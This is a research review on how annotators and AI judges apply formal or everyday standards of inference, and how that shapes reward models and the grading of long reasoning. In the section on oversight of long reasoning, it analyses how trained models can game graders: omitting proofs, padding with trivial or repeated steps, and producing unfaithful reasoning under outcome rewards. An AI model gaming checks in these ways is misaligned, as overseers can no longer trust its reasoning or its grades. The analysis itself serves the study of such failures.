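They also used a real dataset in which annotators had judged some pairs on helpfulness and others on harmlessness, but didn't include the criterion in the training data. When they trained the model on each set alone, the responses themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for one set and 77% for the other. When they combined the sets, this fell to 53%, a sign that the labels followed more than one criterion. They note that annotators who interpret the instructions differently can also apply different criteria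 without any record of it. A mixture of inference standards would arise in this way.

A developer can use the spread cautiously by scoring each response near the bottom of its range. With this rule, one version of the model preferred a harmful response to a safe one on 13.4% of prompts designed to elicit harm, compared with 25.1% for an ordinary reward model. It was slightly less accurate on helpfulness, at 66.2% compared with 68.2%. The rule helps less in choosing between responses A and B, because each has a group that strongly dislikes it, but it might favour a third response that neither group minds much.

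In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues improved on this method by also training on ties and on how strongly annotators preferred the winner. Their model predicted preferences about as well as an ordinary reward model. Given one pair that strongly divided annotators and one they agreed on, it identified the divisive pair about 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2. Another version, which predicted the full range of 1–5 ratings, reached 65% on HelpSteer2. These results are better than chance, but either version would miss many of the disputed items a project might want to examine.

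A wide spread doesn't show why the labels differ. Strict and plain readers could produce the same spread as people who disagree about tone, or people who keep changing their minds.

### What changes when labels are linked to people

The figure of 0.58 could come from the two opposed groups or from a single group in which everyone prefers B 58% of the time. Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons aren't, in general, enough to rank responses by the average of the groups' scores. They also prove that standard methods can't reliably estimate from such data how much people's preferences vary.

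It helps to know that two labels came from the same person, even without knowing who that person is. Suppose every labeller judges responses A and B twice, without being influenced by their earlier answer. If everyone prefers B 58% of the time, the share who choose B both times is

0.58² ≈ 0.34

With the two groups, it is

0.6 × 0.9² + 0.4 × 0.1² = 0.49

The pooled preference is 0.58 in both cases, but the linked labels distinguish them. In practice, people asked about the same item twice would remember their first answer, so Shirali and colleagues train a model on pairs of labels that the same person gave to different items, and use it to estimate the variation. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) discusses related work that recommends richer feedback than a choice between two responses. Asking someone to rank three responses, for example, provides several linked comparisons.

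If a project knows which group each labeller belongs to, it can recover the average score from unanimous panels. Suppose each panel has three plain readers and two strict ones. The chance that all five choose B is 0.9³ × 0.1², or 0.73%, and the chance that all five choose A is 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.08%, so B is nine times as likely to win unanimously. The natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2, and dividing it by five gives B's true average lead, 0.44, whereas ordinary pooling gives 0.32. But fewer than one panel in a hundred is unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three groups, any method that recovers the correct result by training a language model directly on such comparisons has to discard every comparison on which the panel splits. They suggest that training a separate reward model for each group and averaging the scores may be more practical.

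Knowing who gave each label also makes it possible to correct for individual labellers. *PEBS* (2026) proposes estimating how each labeller uses the rating scale and pulling uncertain estimates towards the group's average. This suits differences in general harshness, but differences in strictness about gaps would need a correction that depends on whether the response has a gap. A labeller's standard may also change during a long session, which a single correction per labeller would miss. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers this kind of drift in preference labels generally.

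### Strictness as the thing varied

No published study appears to have varied how strict annotators are about inference and then measured the resulting reward model. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) has a fairly similar design. It trained reward models on 40,000 simulated labels and varied the error rate from 5% to 38%. As errors increased, Bradley-Terry models lost more accuracy than an alternative based on ordinary classification. But the simulated errors were more likely when two responses were close in quality, whereas a strict labeller may confidently reject a response because of a gap in its reasoning. The results therefore don't show how adding stricter labellers would affect a reward model.

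Kalouli and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa on either logical or common-sense labels, and each version leaned towards the labels it had learned from. A reward model would probably learn its labellers' standard too. But RoBERTa was classifying pairs of sentences, and they didn't use its scores to train a language model.

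## Do language models judge inference by formal logic or by everyday reasoning?

Many of the labels that train and test models now come from other models, so the standard of inference those models use matters. The evidence so far is mixed. Models judging proofs were too lenient in some fields and too harsh in others, and models accepted too many inferences from contracts. But proofs and contracts are difficult, so a model that gave a wrong label may have made a mistake rather than applied a different standard. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) used very short arguments, and chose many of them because formal logic and everyday reasoning give opposite answers.

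### Four kinds of argument

Each argument has two labels. One records whether it is valid in standard formal logic, and the other whether people generally accept it in everyday reasoning. This gives four combinations:

| | Acceptable in everyday reasoning | Unacceptable in everyday reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Formally valid | It is raining, and if it rains, the ground gets wet. So the ground is wet. | You must tell the truth, so you must tell the truth or lie. |
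| Formally invalid | You may have cake or fruit, so you may have cake. | It is raining, so it is raining and it is cold. |

The argument about lying is known as Ross's paradox. In standard deontic logic, "you must do A" means you do A in every situation where you meet all your duties. If you tell the truth in all those situations, "you tell the truth or lie" is also true in all of them, by the same rule as in the locked-door example. Ordinary readers object because the conclusion seems to offer lying as a way to do one's duty.

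In the same logic, "you may do A" means that at least one acceptable situation includes A. "You may have cake or fruit" is therefore true even if the host allows only fruit, so "you may have cake" doesn't follow from it. But a guest who heard "you may have cake or fruit" would infer that they may have the cake. Philosophers call this a free choice inference.

The dataset has 200 arguments, 20 for each of ten patterns, and the two labels conflict in six of the patterns. One of these is the vacuous conditional, as in "2 + 2 does not equal 5, so if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside". Classical logic accepts this because it counts an "if" statement as false only when the first part is true and the second part is false. The other three are formally invalid but acceptable according to the everyday labels:

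- It might be raining or snowing, so it might be raining.
- You may take the train, so you may also not take the train.
- It might be raining, so it might not be raining.

Seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, judged whether each conclusion followed, answering "yes", "no" or "undetermined". Four were reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering: two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss and the thinking versions of Olmo 3.1 and Qwen3. The other three were Llama 3.3 70B and the ordinary versions of Olmo 3.1 and Qwen3. In the main comparison, the researchers told these three to reason step by step.

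Ozeki and colleagues summarise the results with a measure they call formalist bias, calculated over the 120 arguments with conflicting labels:

formalist bias = share of answers matching the formal label − share matching the everyday label

A model that always follows formal logic scores 1, and one that always follows everyday reasoning scores −1. "Undetermined" matches neither label.

### Reasoning models follow the textbook

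When the two labels agreed, the reasoning models answered every argument correctly. When the labels conflicted, they mostly gave the formal answer:

| Model | Everyday answers on valid but unacceptable arguments | Everyday answers on invalid but acceptable arguments | Formalist bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (reasoning) | 2.5% | 12.1% | 0.75 |
| gpt-oss-20b (reasoning) | 3.3% | 25.0% | 0.62 |
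| Qwen3 (reasoning) | 2.5% | 40.0% | 0.45 |
| Olmo 3.1 (reasoning) | 22.5% | 34.6% | 0.36 |
| Olmo 3.1 (ordinary) | 42.5% | 47.9% | −0.12 |
| Qwen3 (ordinary) | 66.7% | 55.4% | −0.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (ordinary) | 25.0% | 92.9% | −0.41 |

On vacuous conditionals, the reasoning models gave the everyday answer only 1.3% of the time. Qwen3, for instance, accepted that if the Eiffel Tower is in London, Socrates was born in Greece, citing the truth table for "if". The reasoning models were less formal on some other patterns, giving the everyday answer 36% of the time on arguments like the cake example and 59% of the time on the one about rain or snow.

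The bias score also partly reflects how readily a model answers "yes". The formal answer is "no" for 80 of the 120 arguments and "yes" for 40, so a model that always answered "yes" would score −0.33 without reasoning. Llama's −0.41 is therefore weak evidence that it reasons like an ordinary person. It accepted three quarters of the valid but unacceptable arguments, as a logician would, and its score is negative only because it also accepted nearly all the invalid but acceptable ones. A habit of answering "yes" or "no" can't explain the result for gpt-oss-120b, which accepted most of the valid arguments and rejected most of the invalid ones.

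The score may also understate how formal Olmo is, because it doesn't count "undetermined" as a formal answer. The ordinary version of Olmo chose "undetermined" for a fifth of the conflicting arguments, even when reasoning step by step. If a model gives that answer to the cake argument because the premise doesn't settle whether cake is allowed, it agrees with the logician.

### Telling a model which standard to use

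The researchers then added instructions. One version asked for an everyday, intuitive interpretation based on what people would naturally infer. Another asked for strict formal logic. A mixed version told the model to decide whether the two diverged in this case and then use whichever was more appropriate. The table shows formalist bias under each:

| Model | No added instruction | Everyday | Formal | Mixed |
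|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (reasoning) | 0.75 | −0.01 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| gpt-oss-20b (reasoning) | 0.62 | −0.04 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 (reasoning) | 0.45 | −0.52 | 0.99 | 0.22 |
| Olmo 3.1 (reasoning) | 0.36 | −0.50 | 0.86 | −0.48 |
| Olmo 3.1 (ordinary) | −0.12 | −0.37 | 0.84 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3 (ordinary) | −0.27 | −0.65 | 0.95 | −0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (ordinary) | −0.41 | −0.51 | −0.13 | −0.30 |

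Ozeki and colleagues conclude that prompts give only limited control and that it is easier to get a model to use formal logic than everyday reasoning. The final scores support this, since every model except Llama came close to 1 under the formal instruction, but none came close to −1 under the everyday one, and the two gpt-oss models still split their answers about evenly. Yet the everyday instruction shifted every reasoning model's score more than the formal one did. It lowered gpt-oss-20b's score by 0.66, while the formal instruction raised it by only 0.38, partly because the score was already high. So the wording of a grading prompt can change a model's standard a good deal, even if it doesn't make the model use everyday reasoning consistently.

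The mixed instruction is riskier for a labelling project. It led Olmo's reasoning version to answer like an ordinary person but hardly changed gpt-oss-20b's answers. If a developer lets the judge model choose the standard, the labels will depend on which model is used.

### What the labels "formal" and "everyday" stand for

Some of the remaining distance from −1 may come from the everyday labels. Gemini 3 Flash wrote many of the arguments from a few examples, and annotators with expertise in logic selected the most representative ones for each pattern. Nobody surveyed ordinary readers, and Ozeki and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well individual items match what people would say. It isn't obvious that most people would accept "it might be raining, *therefore* it might not be raining", even if they would usually take the speaker to be unsure. Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic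 Reasoning in Large Language Models*, discusses evidence that people draw such inferences unevenly, going readily from "some" to "not all" but much less readily from "warm" to "not hot". One everyday label for a whole pattern may therefore be wrong for some items.

The formal labels depend on a choice of logic. Ozeki and colleagues use classical logic and its standard extensions to "must", "may" and "might". But Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang's *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that specialists almost universally reject the classical account of what "if" means. For example, classical logic lets you go from "if you strike the match, it will light" to "if you soak the match in water and strike it, it will light". The 29 models that Holliday and colleagues tested, all now old, largely rejected such inferences, as people do. Relevance logics, which require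 a connection between premises and conclusion, reject conditionals that classical logic counts as true only because the "if" part is false.

The classical view still has defenders. *In Defence of the Material Conditional* (2026) argues that the material conditional correctly captures "if" statements that express general laws, and that these statements seem absurd only when we judge them by one particular situation.

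Logicians also disagree about free choice. Adding it to standard deontic logic as an unrestricted rule has an unwelcome result:

1. You may have cake. (premise)
2. So you may have cake or set fire to the kitchen. (adding an "or")
3. So you may set fire to the kitchen. (free choice)

Any single permission would then permit everything. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) calls this problem permission explosion and includes a guarded version of the free choice rule. A logician working in a system with such a rule could accept the cake argument and be just as rigorous. Formalist bias therefore measures how closely a model follows textbook logic, which is narrower than strictness about inference.

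The study also can't establish that training for reasoning causes the bias. The reasoning and ordinary versions of Olmo share a base model but differ in the rest of their training. The Qwen3 comparison is less certain, because the paper lists the reasoning version as having 80 billion parameters in one place and 30 billion in another. The gpt-oss models and Llama have no counterpart.

### The same model with more thinking

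A cleaner test keeps the model fixed and changes only how long it thinks. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Entertain, then Cancel*, using sentences such as "Some teenagers criticize Guy". They asked each model whether it would conclude that the speaker believes not all teenagers criticize Guy. A plain reader would answer "yes" and a literal reader "no". Thinking made 30 of 40 open reasoning models read "some" or "or" significantly more literally.

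The change usually came late in the reasoning. A small Qwen3 model gave the plain reading of "some" 36% of the time when made to answer without reasoning, 52% when stopped after 128 tokens (roughly a hundred words), and 1% by the end of its reasoning. A grader's standard could therefore depend on how much reasoning its operator allows. Reasoning also raised this model's accuracy by 17.5 percentage points on a dataset of indirect answers to yes-or-no questions, so it didn't make the model worse at implied meaning in general.

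Kou and colleagues also tested closed models, and found that the effect of thinking depended on the question. The table shows the change in plain readings, in percentage points, from the least to the most thinking:

| Model | "Would you conclude that the speaker believes it?" | "Does it follow?" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −15.2 | −8.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +19.2 | −9.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +10.8 | −1.3 |

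Much of Sonnet's rise came from a greater tendency to answer "yes" in general, since it also did so more often when the researchers removed the speaker's sentence. Opus seems to have shifted towards the plain reading by a small but real amount on the speaker question, but its change on the other question was too small to distinguish from chance. DeepSeek-V4 also became less literal about "some" with thinking, though the researchers tested it only on the speaker question.

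The question about what follows is closer to a grader's task. On that question, the three closed models gave the plain reading at most 9% of the time, however long they reasoned. This may not show strong formalism, because the "yes" option was that the second sentence "must be true if the first is true", which is nearly the logician's standard. A person might also have chosen "not necessarily", and the models might have answered differently if given NIST's plain-reading definition.

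Models can pick up the literal habit at different stages of training. Before any extra training, Olmo 3 gave the plain reading of "some" 76% of the time when it answered without thinking. This fell to 40% after it trained on written-out reasoning, but was 78% when the same base model instead learned from rewards for solving mathematics problems. For another model, Tülu 3, the figure fell from 46% to 14% during training on preferences. This drop is consistent with preference data passing on a standard of inference, but Kou and colleagues only compared versions of the model before and after that stage. They didn't vary the preferences, so something else in the stage may have been responsible.

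Other evidence complicates the idea that reasoning models are the ones that follow formal logic. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 313 people in four languages. In one item, Mary has said that if Paul mows the lawn, he will get €50, and the lawn is unmown. People tend to conclude that he didn't get the money, which is the "only if" reading from the badge rule. But when told "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven", people take the pizza to be there whether or not he is hungry. Some models followed the truth table and ignored what the speaker implied, and others applied a single interpretation throughout. Whether a model was a reasoning model didn't predict how well it matched the expected human answers.

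Developers have since released stronger models than any of the closed ones in these studies, so which standard the best current judges use remains largely untested.

### Judges who disagree about support but agree on the winner

Models that disagree about what follows can still produce nearly the same preference labels. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) built a preference dataset from 100 questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia. Four models answered each question using only a set of passages, which didn't always include the relevant one. Four other models then judged whether each of the 2,400 responses attempted an answer and, if so, whether the answer was supported by the passages, correct and complete.

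| Judgement | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the response attempted an answer | 99.9% | 50.1% | 0.998 |
| Whether it was faithful to the passages | 84.3% | 74.7% | 0.379 |
| Whether it was correct | 94.2% | 74.7% | 0.771 |
| Whether it was complete | 91.5% | 69.4% | 0.722 |

Franzone and colleagues point out that 86% of the faithfulness labels were "fully supported", which makes chance agreement high and lowers kappa. This explains only part of the low kappa, because chance agreement was just as high for correctness, where kappa was twice as large. The judges also disagreed more often about faithfulness, in 15.7% of comparisons between two judges, against 5.8% for correctness.

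Yet when the researchers rebuilt the dataset from the other judges' labels, 1,119 of the 1,220 preference pairs kept the same winner and only 15 reversed. Most winners stayed the same because faithfulness settled only 169 of the pairs, while whether a response attempted an answer settled 957. A response that attempted an answer beat one that declined if the passages contained the answer, and lost to it if they didn't. Faithfulness counted only when the passages contained the answer and both responses attempted one, with correctness and completeness as further tiebreakers.

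The overall figure is high largely because of the pairs settled by attempting or declining. The researchers report that 99.8% of these, or about 955, kept their winner. Only about 164 of the other 263 pairs, or 62%, did. Most of the rest presumably became ties, because a judge who thinks both responses are fully supported, correct and complete has no reason to prefer either. A reversal is less likely if one judge is simply a little stricter than another, because it requires the judges to rank the two responses in opposite orders.

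A reward model can also do well on this dataset without learning much about what follows from a legal text. Franzone and colleagues' best model chose the right winner 84.9% of the time, but faithfulness had determined the winner in only 24 of the 280 test pairs.

The judges also had no clear standard to apply. Their instructions defined an answer as faithful if the passages "support" its main conclusion and other important claims, but didn't specify whether a likely implication is enough. One example in the instructions leans towards plain reading. The source says that a tenant may end a lease only after giving written notice, and the instructions count the answer that the tenant may end it after giving written notice as fully supported. A logician could object that notice is necessary but may not be sufficient, since the lease might also require the tenant to pay a fee. The researchers didn't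 have legal experts check the judges' labels, so we don't know whether lawyers would have accepted the inference.

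## What does the choice of standard do to the oversight of long reasoning?

In Franzone and colleagues' legal dataset, judges who disagreed about what the passages supported still picked most of the same winners. Such disagreement matters more in long reasoning, where a grader may have to judge dozens of steps and a single bad step often invalidates the whole argument.

### How small differences grow

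Suppose a strict grader wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, perhaps because they skip some algebra, and rejects any argument that contains a flagged step. If each flag is independent of the others, the chance that the grader rejects a sound 50-step argument is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

So the grader is right about 98% of sound steps and wrong about 64% of sound arguments. A slightly more tolerant grader, who wrongly flags 1% of sound steps, rejects far fewer:

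| Sound steps wrongly flagged | Sound 10-step arguments rejected | Sound 50-step arguments rejected | Sound 200-step arguments rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |

These two graders would agree on at least 97% of sound steps, so they would look interchangeable in a step-by-step comparison. But their rejection rates for sound 50-step arguments differ by about 24 percentage points. The gap narrows for very long arguments only because both graders reject nearly everything. To keep wrong rejections of 50-step arguments to 5%, a grader could flag only about one sound step in a thousand.

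Leniency does its damage when a model gets many tries. Suppose a lenient grader misses the flaw in a flawed argument 30% of the time, and a model makes 16 attempts at a problem, all of them flawed. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one attempt passes is

1 − 0.7¹⁶ ≈ 0.997

A developer who keeps any attempt that passes will therefore almost certainly end up with a bad one.

Real errors are rarely independent, because they tend to share causes. A grader who dislikes skipped algebra, for example, will mostly flag steps in terse arguments. Suppose one argument in ten is terse, and the grader flags 20% of the steps in those and none elsewhere. The overall rate is still 2% of steps, but the grader now rejects only about 10% of sound 50-step arguments, all of them terse. That is a much smaller loss than independent errors would cause, but it falls entirely on one style of writing.

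Correlation also changes the second calculation. If all 16 attempts contain the same flaw, and the grader either always catches it or always misses it, the chance that at least one passes drops to 30%. But when one passes, all 16 do, and asking the same grader again won't help. The average number of flawed attempts that pass is 4.8 with or without correlation.

### What each standard rewards

Graders' verdicts often serve as rewards in training, so models learn to write what graders accept. Suppose a model can prove a difficult step correctly 40% of the time, and the grader misses 20% of the mistakes in steps that the model writes out. A written-out step then passes 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 52% of the time. If the grader accepts "clearly, this holds" 70% of the time, the model does better by leaving out the proof. If the grader accepts only 30% of such gaps, the model does better by attempting it.

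A strict grader creates the opposite incentive, which is to split steps into smaller ones. Suppose the grader flags a compressed step 20% of the time but flags each smaller, simpler step only 2% of the time. Splitting the compressed step into five lowers the risk of a flag to about 10% and may well help readers. Splitting it into twelve raises the risk above 20% again. But if the grader almost never flags trivial steps, the model can keep adding them with little risk, and the result is padding.

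The evidence for these arguments about incentives is uneven. In QEDBench, two lenient judges gave slightly higher scores to proofs with more notation, which fits the idea that a proof can score higher by looking rigorous. The evidence is better on what happens when the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning at all.

### Rewarding only the answer

Many developers train models with outcome rewards, which depend only on whether the final answer is correct. This is the most lenient standard possible, since any gap in the reasoning is acceptable. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained small models this way and measured how their written reasoning changed. The main experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 40 tasks, including solving geometry problems and rearranging matrices.

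Their first measure asks whether the model's answer depends on its reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning short at every possible point and checked how likely the model then was to give its final answer:

causal importance = (1/T) × Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

Here T is the number of tokens in the reasoning, pₖ is the probability of the final answer after the first k tokens, and JS measures how far apart two probabilities are. The sum runs over every k from 1 to T. A score near 0 means the model's answer was effectively fixed before it wrote any reasoning.

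The second measure, sufficiency, is whether the reasoning is clear enough to stand alone. The researchers deleted the answer from the reasoning and had another model, GPT-4o mini, predict it, once with the original question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if the two predictions match.

Training improved accuracy, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On one matrix task, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a high-level or incomplete plan, whereas the geometry reasoning became more concrete. The declines are direct evidence that gaps in reasoning can spread when nothing in the reward discourages them, but they don't show how a lenient grader of steps would compare with a strict one.

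This is probably because the model could do many of these tasks without writing out any reasoning. Where both measures ended low, Yu and colleagues got similar or better accuracy by training the model to answer directly. Larger models working on harder problems may depend more on the reasoning they write out.

Causal importance isn't a standard of inference, because a proof can be valid however its author found it. A low score matters for understanding why a model gave an answer, but not for judging whether the answer follows. Sufficiency is closer to a standard of inference, and it is a strict one. A reader who has the matrix can easily follow "Rotate the matrix, then delete the second row," but a verifier without the question can't tell what the result is.

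The researchers found two remedies. One was a small amount of training on good examples of reasoning before the outcome rewards began. The other was to reward the two measures directly, which raised both and kept the accuracy gains. In principle, a model could earn the sufficiency reward by padding its reasoning with a copy of the question. But length alone isn't a sign of such padding, because the reasoning that grew longer in these experiments also tended to score higher on both measures.

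### Checking every step against a source

Much long reasoning starts from documents. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) evaluates each step in answers based on supplied passages. A step is faithful if the passages directly support each of its claims, or if the claims follow from the passages by valid deduction. Ten models produced about 160,000 pieces of reasoning with more than 640,000 steps. Some questions required the models to link facts across Wikipedia passages, and others came from logic exams.

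Three open-weight models then labelled every step as faithful or unfaithful, and agreed unanimously on 79.2% of the steps. Most of the training data came from reasoning on which they fully agreed. For the test set, the researchers chose 437 pieces of reasoning on which the models had disagreed, with 2,044 steps in all. Two pairs of trained annotators each labelled a share of these, and a fifth person settled disagreements. Kappa between the human annotators was 0.82.

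The two figures aren't comparable, so they don't show that people agree more than models do. The 79.2% is raw agreement among three judges on all the steps, or about 86% for an average pair. The 0.82 is corrected for chance and comes from a much smaller set. That set was meant to be difficult, but a piece of reasoning could qualify because of one disputed step even if its other steps were easy. The annotators had also studied the error categories and could set aside material they thought unsuitable. Even so, 0.82 is well above the values of about 0.63 that Kalouli and colleagues and the contract researchers reached with formal definitions, so detailed rules about what counts as support may help.

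The rules are strict about outside knowledge, even when it's true. One question asks for the main airport in the city where a footballer's team has its headquarters. A model wrote that his club, IF Brommapojkarna, is based in Bromma, a district of Stockholm. That is correct, but the passages don't mention it, so the step counts as unfaithful. A plain reader would probably find the fact helpful.

The annotators nevertheless accepted a later step that placed the club in Stockholm. The only support for this in the excerpts the paper prints is a sentence about a coach who left the club for "Stockholm rival Hammarby IF". This suggests that both clubs are in Stockholm but doesn't strictly entail it. The annotators apparently mixed two standards, since they refused a bridging assumption from general knowledge but accepted an implied meaning.

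The badge rule would also be a problem here, because one of the error categories, reversed reasoning, includes treating a sufficient condition as a necessary one. A model that read "if they carry a badge" as "only if they carry a badge" would probably be labeled unfaithful for an inference most people would make.

About half (49.5%) of the pieces of reasoning with an unfaithful step still reached the correct answer. Pham and colleagues take this as a reason to check steps as well as answers. It is a good reason, since some of the steps contradicted the passages. But the figure also includes reasoning whose only fault was using a true fact from outside the passages.

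The researchers also tested what happens when faithfulness becomes part of the reward. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes, and a larger Qwen model judged what share of the resulting steps was faithful:

| Model size | Before training | Rewarded for the answer | Rewarded for the answer and faithful steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 67.7% | 63.6% | 74.6% |
| 4 billion | 77.3% | 77.7% | 78.7% |
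| 8 billion | 78.3% | 76.1% | 79.1% |

Rewarding only the answer made two of the three models less faithful, consistent with the findings of Yu and colleagues. Adding the step reward improved both faithfulness and accuracy at every model size. A second judge, from the Gemma family, gave similar results. But the Qwen judge and a Gemma model had both helped label the data behind the step reward, so the trained models may partly have learned those judges' standard for support.

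The step reward was the share of steps that a small model judged faithful, which favours padding. An answer with three faithful steps out of four scores 0.75. Adding four steps that merely repeat sentences from the source raises the score to 7/8, or 0.875, even though the bad step remains. Pham and colleagues didn't test whether their models learned to do this, so the danger is inferred from the formula. Multiplying the step scores, as Lightman and colleagues did, would remove this incentive but penalise length. Most of the reasoning in the test set was only four or five steps long, so we can't tell from this study how reliable such labels would be over fifty steps.

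### Deciding which proofs experts should read

Models can now produce proofs faster than experts can read them. If only a small share of the proofs are sound, a strict filter may throw away the discoveries, and a lenient one will fill the experts' time with failures. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, set a cap on how many sound proofs a filter may reject, then try to reject as many flawed ones as possible. The number of proofs that experts must read for each sound one they receive is

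1 + (1 − p)(1 − R) / (p(1 − F))

where p is the share of proofs that are sound, R is the share of flawed proofs that the filter rejects, and F is the share of sound proofs that it wrongly rejects. If p and F are both 5%, raising R from 38% to 70% cuts the reading from about 13 proofs to 7.

Their method, OSVerify, checks a proof in two stages. In the first, a model looks for possible errors in the whole proof and then in smaller and smaller parts of it. In the second, a model examines each suspected error separately, with the full proof in view, and decides whether it is imaginary, minor or substantial. One substantial error is enough to reject the proof.

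Under the first-stage instructions, the model should report a gap in a step only if the rest of the proof depends on that step and a competent reader couldn't fill the gap by standard methods. The proof about prime numbers would pass, because any competent reader can supply its missing fact. PRM800K's labellers, by contrast, had to mark a step as bad if checking it took pencil and paper.

The researchers gave the second stage a different policy for each test set. The table shows the share of flawed proofs each method rejected while wrongly rejecting at most 5% of sound ones. In the comparison method, the same model judged each whole proof 16 times, and the filter counted the votes.

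| Test set | A gap is minor if | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (competition problems) | a competent reader can readily fill it | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify (competition problems) | it is a routine detail | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | the proof states the claim and gives a coherent route to it | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

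On the research problems, a gap could count as minor even if a competent reader couldn't readily fill it. The same omission could therefore be enough to fail a competition proof but not a research proof. This may be sensible, since experts accept sketches from one another, but it means the two stages can use different definitions of a gap.

With OSVerify, 46% fewer flawed proofs would reach experts than with voting on average, and 57% fewer with extra training. The researchers didn't measure experts' time. If the flawed proofs that get through are the hardest to refute, experts would save less time than these percentages suggest.

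The test sets are also small. Each has between 35 and 50 sound proofs, so the 5% cap allows only one or two wrong rejections. For the main results, the researchers also used the test proofs to choose how many votes count as a rejection. When they chose this threshold on separate Putnam proofs instead, OSVerify still rejected 45 of 58 flawed proofs and only 2 of 50 sound ones.

The large gain on Putnam100 from extra training may partly reflect the checker learning to recognise official solutions, since the sound proofs there are official solutions and the flawed ones come from AI models. On Hard2Verify, where models wrote all the proofs, the extra training didn't help. The researchers say this is because the second stage, even without training, was already rejecting nearly all the flawed proofs it could, given the errors the first stage had found.

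The voting results suggest that the judge's errors were correlated. If a judge is right more often than not about each proof and its votes are independent, adding votes should bring the verdicts close to perfect. But going from 16 votes to 64 changed the share of flawed proofs rejected from 41.4% to 39.7% on Putnam100, and left it at 35.6% on FirstProof-Eval. The judge seems to have had a consistent tendency to accept or reject particular proofs, which extra votes measured more exactly but did not correct. Rejecting a proof after any single bad vote was no better, because it rejected too many sound proofs on both sets to meet the cap.

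A second check can help with the 50-step problem. If the first stage wrongly flags 2% of sound steps and the second stage wrongly confirms one in twenty of those flags, one sound step in a thousand causes a rejection. The filter rejects about 5% of sound 50-step arguments, compared with 64% for the first stage alone. These figures again assume that errors are independent, but in most of these tests the same model did both jobs.

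Experts' labels weren't a perfect reference either. The researchers re-examined the 42 solutions that Hard2Verify's annotators had accepted in full and relabelled five as flawed. Four contained a false step, and one left out a required part of the argument.

The researchers also used OSVerify with stronger models to review 11 preprints from OpenAI, each on a central problem in its area. OSVerify found mistakes in all 11, which experts confirmed, but the main conclusions still held after the proofs were repaired. Someone judging whether each text is a valid proof as written would have to fail all 11, while an expert judging whether the theorem is now established could pass them.

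### Does formal proof checking end the dispute?

A computer proof checker would seem to make these arguments unnecessary. Lean is the most widely used proof checker among mathematicians, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). A person or, increasingly, a model rewrites a proof as code, and Lean verifies it. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes a tool from the company Axiom that translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and develops a proof, while a separate checker verifies every step.

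Checking a proof in Lean does settle whether the formal steps hold. Lean checks every step the same way however long the proof is, so small error rates don't build up over thousands of steps. Nobody has to decide how large a gap is acceptable, because the code has to supply every step. Longer proofs only need more computing power. A mathematician who checked Anthropic's 13 million lines of code for Fermat's Last Theorem ran out of memory and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean.

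OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October 2026 shows both the value and the limits of such checking. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the manuscripts cover 372 groups of results, and OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. Filtering matters a great deal at this scale. If a model made one flawed attempt at each of 3,600 problems, a filter that missed 1% of those attempts would let 36 through.

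OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. So the three failures had a single cause, and the simple calculations leave out this kind of correlation. Retraction Watch reports that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, with changes that included repaired proofs and clearer hypotheses.

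An ordinary reader, a lawyer and a logician would all reject a step with a wrong sign if they noticed it, so whether it is an error doesn't depend on the choice of standard. The difficulty is noticing it in a long text. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts came with Lean code, and a formal version of the faulty argument wouldn't have passed Lean's check.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but the code doesn't always state the paper's main theorem. Xena reports that it doesn't for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code. One paper's main result is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is one of the paper's corollaries. A plain reader who hears that a manuscript came with Lean code will assume that Lean has checked its main theorem, though that doesn't strictly follow. OpenAI never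 claimed that Lean had checked every main theorem, and had only published the code alongside the papers.

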